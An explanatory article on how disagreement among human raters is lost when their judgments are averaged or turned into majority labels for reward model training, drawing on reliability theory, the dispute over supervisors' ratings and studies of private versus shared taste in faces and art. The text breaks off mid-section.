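# What is lost when preference disagreement is averaged before reward model training

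## How several people's ratings become one training target

A reward model learns from human judgments to score responses. Given a prompt and a response, it outputs one number, which developers use to train a language model or to choose among its outputs. The best-known procedure that uses a reward model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI applied to its InstructGPT models in 2022 and many other developers have used since.

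The usual reward model gives each response a single score, but people disagree about responses. When several people have judged the same response, someone has to turn their judgments into a single training target. This happens before training, so the reward model cannot recover any information lost in that step.

### What developers do with the score

Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course on RLHF, describes the common construction. Developers take an existing language model and add a small layer that converts its internal state at the end of the response into a number. In reinforcement learning, the language model in training (the policy) writes responses to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The quantity to maximise is

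$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the response and r is the score. The last term, weighted by β, penalizes the policy π for moving too far from the model it started as.

Rejection sampling is simpler. The language model writes several responses to each prompt, and developers fine-tune it on the highest-scoring one. In *CharacterFlywheel*, an account of how Meta trains its chat characters, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) also require that response to clear a minimum score. With both methods, the raters' judgments reach the language model only through r.

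### Where human ratings enter in 2026

Much of today's training doesn't use such ratings. If a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or code, the check can serve as the reward. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes this method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as RLHF with a checking function in place of the reward model. According to *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), training on checkable or rubric-graded tasks is now a standard stage, and human experts contribute by building the tasks. Mellum 2's reinforcement learning uses no reward model. Every prompt in it has an unambiguous automatic check, and the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the noise of a learned reward as a reason to avoid one.

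Developers train on human preferences when there is no right answer to check against, such as which of two poems is better or which tone is kinder. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses automatic verifiers for tasks with checkable answers and a reward model that learns from preference pairs for the rest. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) also includes both kinds of training stage for its larger model, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among its post-training data. Social chat seems to rely most on human judgment, as trained annotators' preferences were the primary reward signal for Meta's characters.

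Developers often use ratings they did not collect. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) takes its RLHF data from the public human preference dataset HelpSteer3, some of the votes on the public comparison site Arena, and synthetic safety examples. *Rufus-Air* (2026) collects no new labels and takes its scores from an open, ready-made reward model. How votes are combined in a public dataset can therefore affect language models whose developers never saw those votes.

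Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many new teams use AI feedback because human data is expensive and slow to buy, and that the balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown outside the laboratories.

### Two ways to train the reward model

Regression starts from ratings. Each rater scores a response by itself, say from 1 to 5, and the reward model learns to predict the mean rating, the average of the scores that several raters gave to the same response. The loss for one response is the squared error

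$$L_{\text{reg}} = \left(r(x,y) - \bar{y}\right)^2$$

where ȳ is the mean rating. Training on every rating separately might look like a way to keep the disagreement. With a single output it is not, because for k ratings y₁ to yₖ

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(r - y_i\right)^2 = \left(r - \bar{y}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(y_i - \bar{y}\right)^2$$

and the last term does not depend on r. The best single score is the mean rating either way. The spread of the ratings adds a constant to the loss and changes nothing else.

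The other method starts from comparisons. A rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one. The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, makes the probability of preferring response A to response B a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Adding ten points to every score would leave all these probabilities as they are, so only differences carry meaning. Training makes the observed choices as probable as possible, which comes to minimising

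$$L_{\text{BT}} = -\log \sigma\left(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\right)$$

with y_c for the chosen response and y_r for the rejected one.

A probability of 60% in this formula may describe one person who would pick A six times in ten, or a population in which six people in ten always pick A, and the loss is the same in both cases.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compares regression with Bradley–Terry training, using ratings and comparisons collected for the same prompts and responses. On RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model ranks the better of two responses higher, regression on helpfulness reached 93.0. The plain Bradley–Terry loss reached 91.5, and a version that gives strong preferences more weight reached 92.7. The gap is small, and both methods learned from targets that already combined several annotators' judgments.

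Some newer reward models write out their reasoning before they score responses, but training still reduces their judgments to scores. For example, the reward model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) can judge a pair of responses under several principles at once, but RLHF uses only its overall scores.

### Four ways to get one target from several people

The mean is the natural choice for ratings, and it also works for graded comparisons. Wang and colleagues asked three to five annotators to score how much better one response was than another, from −3 to 3. They took the three closest scores for each pair of responses, discarded the pair if even those were far apart, and otherwise averaged them.

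When raters simply choose between two responses, their votes are usually reduced to a majority label, which records only the response most of them preferred. A 3–2 vote and a 5–0 vote then produce the same training example. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, both push the reward model to widen the score gap between the two responses without limit, because a wider gap always fits the majority label better. Strength of preference is often discarded even when raters record it. Lambert reports that Anthropic's early annotators used an eight-point scale, but the reward model was trained only on which response they preferred.

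The vote share (or soft label) is a milder alternative: the fraction p of raters who preferred response A becomes the target.

$$L_{\text{soft}} = -\,p\log\sigma(r_A - r_B) - (1-p)\log\left(1 - \sigma(r_A - r_B)\right)$$

The loss is lowest where the predicted probability equals p. For a 3–2 vote, that means a modest score difference of about 0.41. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains Bradley–Terry models on both kinds of target, using public datasets with several annotators per comparison. A vote share shows how divided the raters were, but not who voted which way or whether the same people are repeatedly in the minority.

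Developers can also drop contested items. Meta did this with training data for image generation during chats, keeping only examples with high consensus among several reviewers. The rationale is that a disputed label is more likely to be wrong. But the remaining data then shows high agreement partly because developers removed the disputed examples, and the reward model gets no examples from the questions on which people differ most.

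The cheapest option is to have one rater per item. When a chat product shows a user two answers and records the click, that user is the only rater for the pair, so the dataset shows no disagreement, though its users may disagree a great deal. If one user prefers the short answer and another, with a similar prompt, prefers the long one, the reward model has to fit both clicks with one scoring function. The averaging then happens inside the reward model, and nobody can measure how much the users disagreed.

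Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, say that current practice is to use majority labels and to filter out or down-weight contested items. They trace this to an assumption that combining conflicting answers recovers the true signal. They think the assumption is reasonable when raters share an understanding of what they are judging, hold stable views and have an interface that captures those views, because disagreement is then mostly random error. Many comparisons between a clearly good response and a clearly bad one probably meet these conditions, but it is much less obvious that judgments of harm, tone or political neutrality do.

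### What 1, 1, 5, 5 and 5 can mean

Suppose five people rate a response on a scale from 1 to 5, and their scores are 1, 1, 5, 5 and 5. The mean rating is 3.4, although nobody gave a score between 2 and 4.

Perhaps the response is good and all five raters would say so after a proper reading, but two of them misread the prompt or were hurrying to finish a batch. If the same people rated it again next week, most of the 1s would turn into 5s.

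Five raters may disagree about a response because they want different things. Three like that it is long and thorough, while the other two wanted two sentences and gave it a 1. Those two would give it a 1 again next week.

The five numbers are identical in both cases, so anything computed from them, such as the mean, majority or variance, is identical too. Telling the cases apart requires other information, such as a second rating from the same people or their scores on other long responses.

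Suppose three people rate one response 5 and two rate it 1, while all five rate a second response 4. The second has the higher mean, 4.0 against 3.4, so a reward model that fits the means will favour it. If the 1s were careless and all five people really prefer the first response, the model favours the wrong one. Averaging doesn't cancel these errors, because errors on a response that deserves the top score can only lower its mean. If the 1s were sincere, favouring the second response is defensible as a compromise that leaves nobody unhappy. A majority vote would choose the first response, three to two. When raters are sincere, a developer who chooses between the mean and a majority vote is therefore choosing whose wishes count, and can do so without noticing.

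Scores like these occur in real data. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) examines two datasets with repeated human annotations and finds that disagreement often forms clusters or opposite poles, rather than the small scatter around the mean that simple error would suggest. This is some evidence of real differences between people, but not proof, because a prompt that is easy to misread will also split its raters into two clusters. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of labels for hateful and offensive posts, notes the same difficulty. With three annotators per post, a 2–1 split may reflect a difference in values or one person's misreading. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from the same course, still lists whether disagreement is noise or signal as an open question.

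### What a better fit to the mean shows

It helps to split a rating into parts. Write the score that rater i gives to response j as

$$y_{ij} = u_i + q_j + p_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

The term u is rater scale use, simplified here to how high or low a person generally scores. Shared quality, q, depends only on the response and is the same for all raters. Stable personal preference, p, is specific to one rater and one response and stays the same when that rater judges the response again. Rating error, e, varies each time the same rater judges the same response.

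Reward models usually predict a mean rating better than they predict any one person's ratings. This doesn't show whether averaging removed e or p, because averaging over more raters shrinks both, and at the same rate if raters' preferences and errors are independent of one another. In the example above, a reward model that outputs 3.4 has zero error against the mean and a mean squared error of 3.84 against the five individual scores. Both figures are the same whether the two low raters were careless or sincere.

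Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each of a set of response pairs from Meta's user traffic, then trained reward models on different versions of the labels. The models that score each response separately matched one randomly chosen annotator's label 59% to 60% of the time, hardly better than a baseline without the new data. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, they were right about 71% of the time, compared with 66.8% for the baseline. Nie and colleagues adopt one of the two explanations for this gap, concluding that single labels are too noisy to measure progress and that consensus gives a stable ground truth.

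Noise may well account for most of the disagreement, but the experiment cannot show this. When the verdict on a pair isn't unanimous, it is split two to one, so even a perfect predictor of the majority matches a randomly drawn annotator only two times in three. That limit is the same whether the dissenting annotator clicked the wrong button or prefers a different sort of conversation, and selecting only unanimous pairs removes both kinds of case. Training on one random label per pair worked as well as training on the unanimous pairs alone (71.0% against 70.9% on the agreed set), so the reward model could learn what annotators have in common from single labels. The size of p in these data remains unknown because no annotator in the comparison judged the same pair twice.

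## Why an average fits better: the reliability of combined ratings

A mean rating is easier to predict than one person's rating, and psychologists worked out by how much in 1910. Their calculation uses a single number, the correlation between two raters, which can be the same whether the raters disagree because they are careless or because their tastes differ.

### What two raters have in common

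Of the four parts of a rating, rater scale use (u) can be removed first. A lenient rater adds roughly the same amount to every score, so subtracting each rater's average removes most of this effect, as long as the raters saw responses of similar quality. This can make a large difference to reliability. In *Reliability*, a handbook chapter on measurement in psychology, Revelle and Condon (2014) give an example in which four judges score the same six people, and the judges' averages range from 2.5 to 7.7. The reliability of a single judge is 0.29 if differences in leniency count as error and 0.71 if they don't.

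What remains is shared quality (q), stable personal preference (p) and rating error (e). Two people who rate the same responses have q in common. If one person's preferences and errors are unrelated to the other's, they have nothing else in common, and the covariance of their ratings is the variance of q. Dividing by the variance of a single rating gives the correlation between them:

$$\rho_1 = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_p^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

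The correlation between two raters is the single-rater reliability, the share of variance in one person's ratings that comes from shared quality. It depends on preference and error only through the sum of their variances, so even a precise measurement of it can't separate the two.

### From one rater to k raters

The mean of k raters keeps all of q. The preferences and errors of different people partly cancel, and the variance of each falls to 1/k of what it was. Composite reliability is therefore

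$$\rho_k = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + (\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_e^2)/k} = \frac{k\rho_1}{1 + (k-1)\rho_1}$$

The second form comes from dividing the numerator and denominator by the variance of a single rating. It is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown each published in 1910. According to Revelle and Condon, Brown had given people simple tasks, such as crossing out every e and r in jumbled French text, and repeated them two weeks later to find out how reliable the average of a person's two scores was. Averaging those scores cancelled fluctuation from one day to another. Averaging ratings from different people cancels differences in taste as well as fluctuation.

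The same arithmetic gives the correlation between an average and anything outside the panel, including a reward model's scores. If those scores correlate at r₁ with one rater's ratings, their correlation with the mean of k raters is

$$r_k = r_1\sqrt{\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho_1}}$$

If single-rater reliability is 0.25 and a model correlates at 0.30 with one rater, the same model will correlate at 0.47 with the mean of five raters and 0.56 with the mean of twenty.

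Tsujimoto, Hamilton and Berger (1990), in *Averaging Multiple Judges to Improve Validity*, found that a simple equation predicted the gains from adding judges extremely accurately, and that these gains could be very large when the judges' ratings overlapped little. They attribute the gains to a reduction in random error. But ratings may also overlap little because judges are attending to different things, and the formula above gives the same gain for either cause.

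### The best correlation a model can reach

Suppose a model has learned q exactly. Its covariance with the mean rating is the variance of q, so its correlation with the mean is

$$\text{corr}(q, \bar{y}) = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q\sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + (\sigma_p^2+\sigma_e^2)/k}} = \sqrt{\rho_k}$$

A model that scores responses without knowing who will rate them cannot be expected to do better. Researchers call this limit the noise ceiling.

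A human rater predicts the same mean much less accurately, because the rater's own preferences and errors lower the correlation. The correlation between one rater and the mean of k others is √(ρ₁ρₖ). With a single-rater reliability of 0.25 and twenty other raters, this is 0.47, compared with 0.93 for the perfect model. A model can therefore predict the mean better than the typical human simply because its scores contain no individual taste or error.

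### Two pools with the same reliability

This example compares two pools of raters, with leniency already removed from their ratings and the variance of shared quality set to 1. The raters in pool A all want the same thing but rate carelessly, while those in pool B rate carefully but want different things.

| | Pool A | Pool B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of shared quality | 1 | 1 |
| Variance of stable personal preference | 0 | 2.4 |
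| Variance of rating error | 3 | 0.6 |
| Reliability of one rater | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Reliability of the mean of five | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Reliability of the mean of twenty | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Retest consistency of one rater | 0.25 | 0.85 |

A reward model that has learned shared quality correlates at 0.50 with one rater, 0.79 with the mean of five and 0.93 with the mean of twenty. The figures are the same for both pools, so a developer who looks only at fit to the mean cannot tell which pool supplied the ratings.

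Asking the same people to rate the responses again distinguishes the two pools. One person's two ratings of a response share only q in pool A, which is 1 part in 4, but they share both q and p in pool B, which together are 3.4 parts in 4.

Averaging enough ratings removes nearly all of the 3 units of variance that raters don't share. In pool A, all of this variance is error, so removing it only helps. In pool B, 2.4 of the 3 units are differences in preference, which make up 60% of the variance of a single rating, and averaging discards them as if they were noise.

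If all the parts follow normal distributions and the model picks the response with the higher shared quality from a random pair, its pick matches the order of one rater's scores 67% of the time in both pools. In pool A, the mismatches are all slips, without which the rater would always agree with the model. In pool B, the rater's settled preference agrees with the model on only 68% of pairs, and two raters' settled preferences conflict on 40%. A separate model for each rater would gain nothing in pool A, but in pool B it could in principle raise the correlation with that rater's scores from 0.50 to 0.92.

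Retest consistency has weaknesses of its own. Revelle and Condon's tutorial *Reliability from α to ω* divides a score into a lasting trait, a passing state, something specific to the item, and error. If the second rating comes an hour after the first, a passing mood can look like a stable preference. People may also remember their first answer. Both effects make pool A look more like pool B, and a longer gap between ratings reduces them.

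### Training on single ratings or on their mean

If a reward model gives each response one score and is trained with squared error, its average loss on a response's separate ratings exceeds its loss on their mean by the same amount, whatever the score. Each error is the difference between the score and the mean plus the difference between the mean and the rating. When the errors are squared and added up, the cross terms cancel because deviations from a mean sum to zero.

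The same holds for a whole dataset. If every response has k ratings, the total loss on single ratings is k times the total loss on means, plus a constant that does not depend on the model's predictions. The same function minimizes both losses, and their gradients differ only by the factor k, which a developer can offset by adjusting the learning rate.

In either pool, a model that has learned q has an average squared error of 3 against single ratings, 0.6 against the mean of five ratings and 0.15 against the mean of twenty. If a developer replaces single ratings in the test set with five-person means, the error falls by 80% even though the model is the same.

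The equality can fail when responses have different numbers of ratings. If one response has ten ratings and another has two, training on single ratings gives the first five times the weight, while training on means weights them equally. Weighting each mean by its number of ratings restores the equality. The result also depends on squared error, since under absolute error the best single score for a set of ratings is their median. And it holds only for models that don't receive the rater's identity. A model that does can learn p from single ratings, but not from means.

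### Votes and majority labels

The Bradley–Terry loss behaves in the same way if the votes stay intact. Suppose a fraction v of n raters voted for response A. The losses on each vote add up to n times the vote-share loss, L_soft, so training on the votes is the same as training on the vote share with weight n. The loss still includes a part that the model cannot change. For a 3–2 vote, the minimum of L_soft is about 0.67, reached when the model predicts 60%. For a unanimous vote, L_soft can approach zero, so a test set of unanimous pairs will show a lower loss for this reason alone.

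Averaging the votes doesn't change the loss, which is linear in v, but a majority label does because it rounds v to 0 or 1 before the loss is computed. Rounding can even reverse which response the model scores higher. Suppose three prompts each have a long and a short response that differ only in length, and the model can learn only one score difference between long and short. Five raters prefer the long response 5–0 on one prompt and the short one 3–2 on each of the other two. Long responses get 9 of the 15 votes, so a model trained on votes or vote shares scores them 0.41 higher. With majority labels, the long response wins once and loses twice, so the model scores it 0.69 lower.

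Rounding to a majority label also makes raters look more united than they are. If each rater independently picks A with a probability of 60%, the majority in a panel of five picks A 68% of the time, and the majority in a panel of 101 does so about 98% of the time. A model trained on these labels learns distorted probabilities, and the distortion grows with the size of the panel, even though the vote share tends to get closer to 60%.

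### What averaging leaves in

Errors cancel only if they differ from one rater to another. Suppose that shared quality consists of what the developer wanted to measure, t, and an error that all raters make, b:

$$q_j = t_j + b_j$$

As the panel grows, the mean approaches t + b. If most people mistake a confident tone for accuracy, averaging the ratings of a thousand people will produce a very precise measurement that includes the mistake. The shared bias b will also make the ratings look more reliable, because it makes raters agree. Revelle and Condon warn that the "true score" of classical test theory is only the score one would expect on average, so it includes any systematic bias in the observations.

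*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) compares ratings by 36 people with those of a GPT-5 judge. Adding people to a panel substantially raised its correlation with the population mean, while averaging several runs of the judge raised the judge's correlation only modestly. Separate runs of one model presumably repeat most of the same mistakes, so averaging them removes little of the error.

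High reliability in a combined rating doesn't show that the raters were judging the same thing, either. Revelle and Condon take ten questions from a personality questionnaire, five about neuroticism and five about openness. Cronbach's alpha, the usual reliability coefficient, is 0.70 for the ten questions together, a value many researchers would accept, even though the neuroticism half and the openness half correlate at only 0.07.

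The same can happen with people. Suppose ten raters form two camps of five, with a correlation of 0.6 between members of the same camp and none between the camps. The average correlation over all pairs of raters is 0.27, which gives a composite reliability of 0.78 under the Spearman–Brown formula. Another panel drawn from the same two camps would produce similar means, but those means would be a compromise between two unrelated tastes rather than a measure of shared quality.

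### The dispute over supervisors' ratings

Personnel psychologists have argued for decades about whether differences between supervisors' ratings of the same employee are error. In *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* (1996), Viswesvaran and colleagues pooled the existing studies and put the reliability of one supervisor's rating of overall job performance at 0.52.

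Researchers use this figure to correct other results. If a hiring test correlates at 0.30 with supervisors' ratings, dividing by √0.52 gives 0.42 as the estimated correlation with error-free ratings. The correction treats everything that two supervisors don't share as error.

Murphy and DeShon objected in *Interrater correlations do not estimate the reliability of job performance ratings* (2000) that supervisors differ systematically, so variance between raters is not random measurement error and the correlation between raters is not a reliability coefficient. One supervisor may see an employee mostly with clients, while another sees the same employee managing logistics. If the employee is good at one and poor at the other, the supervisors can give different ratings and both be right.

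Schmidt, Viswesvaran and Ones defended the usual practice in *Reliability is not validity and validity is not reliability* (2000), a reply to Murphy and DeShon. They argued that the correlation between raters is the right coefficient because it captures error from leniency, passing moods, random slips, and halo, a general impression that influences every specific judgment. They accused their critics of confusing reliability with validity, which concerns whether a supervisor's view of an employee is correct. They wrote that following Murphy and DeShon would leave psychology without any usable measurement model, a conclusion they called nihilistic.

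Murphy and DeShon answered in *Progress in psychometrics* that generalizability theory gives better estimates. This method estimates the variance from each source separately, and researchers decide which sources count as error for their purpose.

Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues, in *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*, later measured how much reliability depends on whether rater variance is counted as error. They analysed ratings of managers in two British samples. In the first, after averaging over all questions and raters, about half of the variance came from general differences between the managers and almost all the rest from the raters. Reliability was 0.50 when all the rater variance was counted as error, and 0.69 when up to 38% of it was counted as legitimate differences in perspective. In the second sample, it rose from 0.49 to 0.66.

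The 38% is a weak point because Jackson and colleagues took it from research on assessment centres, where assessors judge how candidates perform in a series of exercises. Nobody knows whether supervisors' ratings contain a similar share, and the paper presents the result as a theoretical estimate. The data also had no repeat ratings, so they can't distinguish a supervisor's lasting view of a manager from the effect of a bad mood on the day of the appraisal.

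Retests suggest that much of the disagreement between raters lasts. When the same supervisor rates the same employees twice, the ratings correlate at about 0.81, well above the 0.52 between different supervisors, although the supervisor's leniency and memory contribute to the higher figure.

*An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) revises the figure of 0.52 to 0.65, based on 132 samples, with 0.57 for managers and 0.68 for other employees. It advises against using one overall average. But a better estimate of the correlation between supervisors does not settle the original dispute, because that correlation depends on p and e only through their sum.

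Schmidt's side has the stronger case when there is a fact to get right. A supervisor who dislikes an employee may underrate them year after year, and those ratings would have high retest consistency but still be wrong. So a difference between raters isn't worth keeping just because it is stable. The argument is much weaker when the question is which of two poems someone prefers, because a person who prefers the same poem every time isn't wrong about it. Many of the judgments that reward models learn from, such as helpfulness, probably involve both fact and preference. The psychologist Truman Kelley, whom Revelle and Condon quote, pointed out in 1942 that a reliability coefficient depends partly on what the investigator assumes, and the choice of what to call error is one such assumption.

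### Noise ceilings in recent research

Several papers from 2026 judge how well a model agrees with people by comparing their correlation with a ceiling, the square root of composite reliability. This is sensible because a correlation of 0.26 is close to a ceiling of 0.30 but far below one of 0.95.

Parkinson, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*, collected 3,669 ratings of how safe 494 street scenes felt. They split each image's raters into random halves, correlated the two sets of means and used the Spearman–Brown formula to get a reliability of 0.525 for the full panel. The ceiling on a model's correlation with the panel means is the square root of that, about 0.72, although the paper reports 0.737. Their classifier's correlation was 0.125 with single ratings and 0.262 with each image's mean rating. Averaging alone accounts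 for most of that increase, since the formula for r_k predicts about 0.24 from their estimate of 0.138 for the reliability of one rating.

The same data suggest that correcting for rater leniency can also remove real disagreement. Participants who identified as women or girls gave lower safety ratings to streets in all three of the classifier's risk classes. The comparison was exploratory and the groups were small, but if the difference is real, subtracting each rater's average would remove the evidence that women and girls feel less safe on these streets.

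The ceiling on model performance is often confused with human performance. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) distinguishes how well a typical rater agrees with the other raters from how well an ideal, noise-free model agrees with the mean. These two limits can be very far apart. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) uses fluency scores from 80 raters, whose mean has a reliability of 0.979. A perfect model could reach a correlation of 0.99 with that mean. One trained rater, with a reliability of 0.371, should reach about 0.60, and the measured correlation was 0.62.

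Kolling, Moussa and colleagues (2026), in *SCRIBE*, asked people how strongly various properties apply to a word, such as how strongly "knife" suggests harm. They report that their system's correlation with the mean of eight people's ratings is 75% to 81% of the ceiling, and describe 100% as human-level agreement. This description understates how well the system does compared with one person. For words out of context, one person's ratings had a reliability of 0.40 and the eight-person mean had a reliability of 0.84, so a typical person should correlate at about 0.58 with such a mean, while the system reached 0.73.

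Comparing a model with an average rating, but experts with each other, can also exaggerate the model's advantage. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), an AI judge correlated at 0.715 with the mean of 16 experts, while pairs of experts correlated at only 0.158. The paper concludes that the judge aligns with collective expert opinion more consistently than one expert aligns with another. By the formulas above, however, one expert should correlate at about 0.34 with the mean of the other fifteen, and the judge at about 0.33 with a single expert. These figures are rough because the paper uses rank correlations. When both are compared with the mean, or both with a single expert, the judge's correlation is still about twice an expert's, rather than more than four times.

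*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* reports a measure that avoids some of this confusion. Its GPT-5 judge agreed with the mean of the other participants better than 29 of the 36 individuals did, which sounds close to superhuman, but the same judge agreed with the group about as well as the averaged ratings of two randomly chosen participants did.

Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, extends the ceiling to datasets where some items have more raters, or more disagreement, than others. The perfect predictor is the expected mean rating for each item, which is the function that minimises squared error. Its correlation with the observed means is

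$$\rho\text{-Perfect} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(\bar{y}) - \text{mean}_j\left(s_j^2/m_j\right)}{\text{Var}(\bar{y})}}$$

where item j has m ratings with a sample variance of s². The subtracted term estimates how much of the variation between means is an accident of who happened to rate which item.

The measure helps show why a model does badly. On a set of speech recordings with five ratings each, a model that predicts sound quality had a correlation of 0.873 against a ceiling of 0.954. On recordings with bursts of distortion, its correlation was only 0.392, but the ceiling was also lower, at 0.701. Unreliable ratings explain part of the drop, but the model still has plenty of room to improve.

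The square of ρ-Perfect should equal the correlation between the mean ratings of two similar panels. Cumlin knew of no public dataset whose items had gone through two rounds of rating, so he split the raters of existing datasets into two groups. For speech quality in one dataset, the square of ρ-Perfect was 0.798 and the correlation between the groups was 0.801. For films in the MovieLens dataset, the figures were 0.734 and 0.728.

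Cumlin lists individual taste among the sources of noise, along with the time of day and the rater's last meal. This is correct for predicting a film's mean rating, but it would make little sense for a service that recommends films, which has to predict what one viewer will like. Such a service can exceed the ceiling for a single rating by learning that viewer's taste.

Splitting the raters into two groups cannot show whether their disagreement is random or reflects stable tastes, because differences in taste between the groups also count as noise. Having the same raters repeat their ratings would show this. In pool A, the means of two five-person panels correlate at 0.625 whether the second panel consists of new people or the same ones. In pool B, the correlation is 0.625 with new people and 0.925 with the same five.

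## Ratings of faces and artworks: separating taste from error

Some psychologists who study beauty ask the same people to rate the same pictures twice, which lets them separate taste from error. This design became prominent through a dispute about faces. Researchers had often reported that people largely agree about who is attractive, usually citing a high Cronbach's alpha. Applied to raters, alpha measures the reliability of their mean rating, so eighty raters whose ratings correlate with one another at only 0.10 still give an alpha of 0.90. In *Once more*, Hönekopp (2006) objected that researchers had misread alpha and that nobody had the data needed to compare shared standards of beauty with personal ones.

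### Two ratings from each person

*Beholding Beauty* (Rigotti, 2014), a thesis that builds on Hönekopp's work, describes his procedure. Raters first saw each photograph for two seconds, to settle how they would use the scale. They then saw each face again for five seconds and rated its attractiveness from 1 to 7. They repeated the whole session a week later.

The second session separates stable personal preference from rating error. Once leniency is out of the scores, and if errors in the two sessions are unrelated,

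$$\begin{aligned}
\text{covariance of two raters' scores} &= \sigma_q^2 \\
\text{covariance of one rater's two scores} &= \sigma_q^2 + \sigma_p^2 \\
\text{variance of a single score} &= \sigma_q^2 + \sigma_p^2 + \sigma_e^2
\end{aligned}$$

Subtracting each line from the one below it gives the variance of stable personal preference and then the variance of error.

Hönekopp calls the variance of q shared taste and the variance of p private taste, which he defines as a judge's replicable disagreement with shared taste. His beholder index is the private part of the stable variance:

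$$bi_1 = \frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_q^2} \qquad\qquad bi_2 = \frac{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_u^2}{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_u^2 + \sigma_q^2}$$

An index of 0 means that all lasting differences between ratings come from the faces, and an index of 1 means that raters have no taste in common. The two versions differ in how they treat leniency, u. Someone who gives low marks to every face may be using the scale harshly or may find few people attractive. Hönekopp saw no way to tell which, so he reported both versions. Neither version includes error. The two pools of raters in the previous section, which had identical correlations with the mean, have bi₁ values of 0 and 0.71.

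### Why some sources say half and others 60%

Hönekopp concluded that private taste is about as powerful as shared taste. Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018), in *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, cite a bi₁ of 0.49 from his first experiment, meaning that private taste accounted for 49% of the stable variance and shared taste for 51%. According to Rigotti, Hönekopp's other two experiments used more varied raters and faces, and the indices rose only slightly.

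*Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (Leder, Goller and colleagues, 2016) gives a higher figure for shared taste. Its indices of private taste for faces were 0.36 and 0.44, which leave 64% or 56% for shared taste. *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* (Grandas, Cely-Acosta and colleagues, 2026) cites both this study and Hönekopp for the estimate that shared taste accounts for roughly 60% of the variance in attractiveness ratings, but that figure comes only from the 2016 study.

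The beholder index leaves out error, so the 60% is not a share of all the variance in ratings. Shared taste accounted for 45% of the total variance in the data of Leder and colleagues. *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces* (Albohn, Uddenberg and Todorov, 2022) attributes about 33% of the total variance in Hönekopp's data to shared taste and 26% to private taste, or 45% to private taste if leniency counts as taste.

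The remaining gap between a half and 60% may have come from the choice of photographs. Hönekopp had warned that a set of similar faces would make private taste look larger, so Leder and colleagues used a pre-test to choose 50 faces from the more attractive half and 50 from the less attractive half. A wider range of faces raises the variance of q and lowers the index, even if nobody's taste changes. Kramer and colleagues found an index of only 0.31 with photographs of celebrities aged roughly 20 to 70, whereas Hönekopp's faces were aged 16 to 37. They suggest that their student raters agreed that older faces were less attractive.

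The beholder index depends on both the items and the raters, and so does agreement in a preference dataset. Adding some obviously bad responses would increase measured agreement among annotators without making their preferences any more alike.

### Faces and abstract paintings

Leder and colleagues had 95 women, mostly psychology students in Vienna, rate 100 male faces for attractiveness and 100 abstract paintings for liking. They followed Hönekopp's procedure, with a second session a week later. Half of the women rated by their own taste. With leniency and the small session effects removed, the variance in this half's ratings divides as follows.

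| | Faces | Abstract paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Shared quality | 50% | 19% |
| Stable personal preference | 29% | 55% |
| Rating error | 21% | 27% |
| Part of the disagreement that is stable preference | 59% | 67% |

The last row shows how much of the disagreement that averaging removes was taste for these pictures. Most of the disagreement reappeared when raters judged them again a week later. For the paintings, Cronbach's alpha was 0.92, so another panel of the same size would have produced much the same means, but two-thirds of the variance that averaging reduced was taste. The bi₁ for paintings was 0.74, about twice the figure for faces.

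The other half of the women were told to ignore their own taste and rate each picture as people in general would. This lowered bi₁ from 0.36 to 0.27 for faces and from 0.74 to 0.68 for paintings. Leder and colleagues did not test these differences for significance because they knew of no adequate way to do it. For faces, the two groups' mean ratings correlated at 0.98, so the women knew well what others find attractive. For paintings, the correlation was 0.64. Unreliable means can't explain this lower figure, since an alpha of 0.92 in both groups would allow a correlation of about 0.92. The women's guesses about what people like in abstract art differed systematically from what the other women liked. Developers who ask annotators to judge on behalf of a typical user may have the same problem where tastes vary widely.

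### Judgments of gender, dominance and resemblance

Kramer and colleagues extended the method to other judgments of faces. Each of 60 students rated 200 photographs on one trait and then, without warning, rated them all again. For unfamiliar faces, judgments of how masculine or feminine a face looks correlated at 0.79 between raters and 0.87 between one rater's two attempts. For dominance, the correlations were 0.37 and 0.62.

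Dividing agreement by retest consistency gives the shared part of the stable variance:

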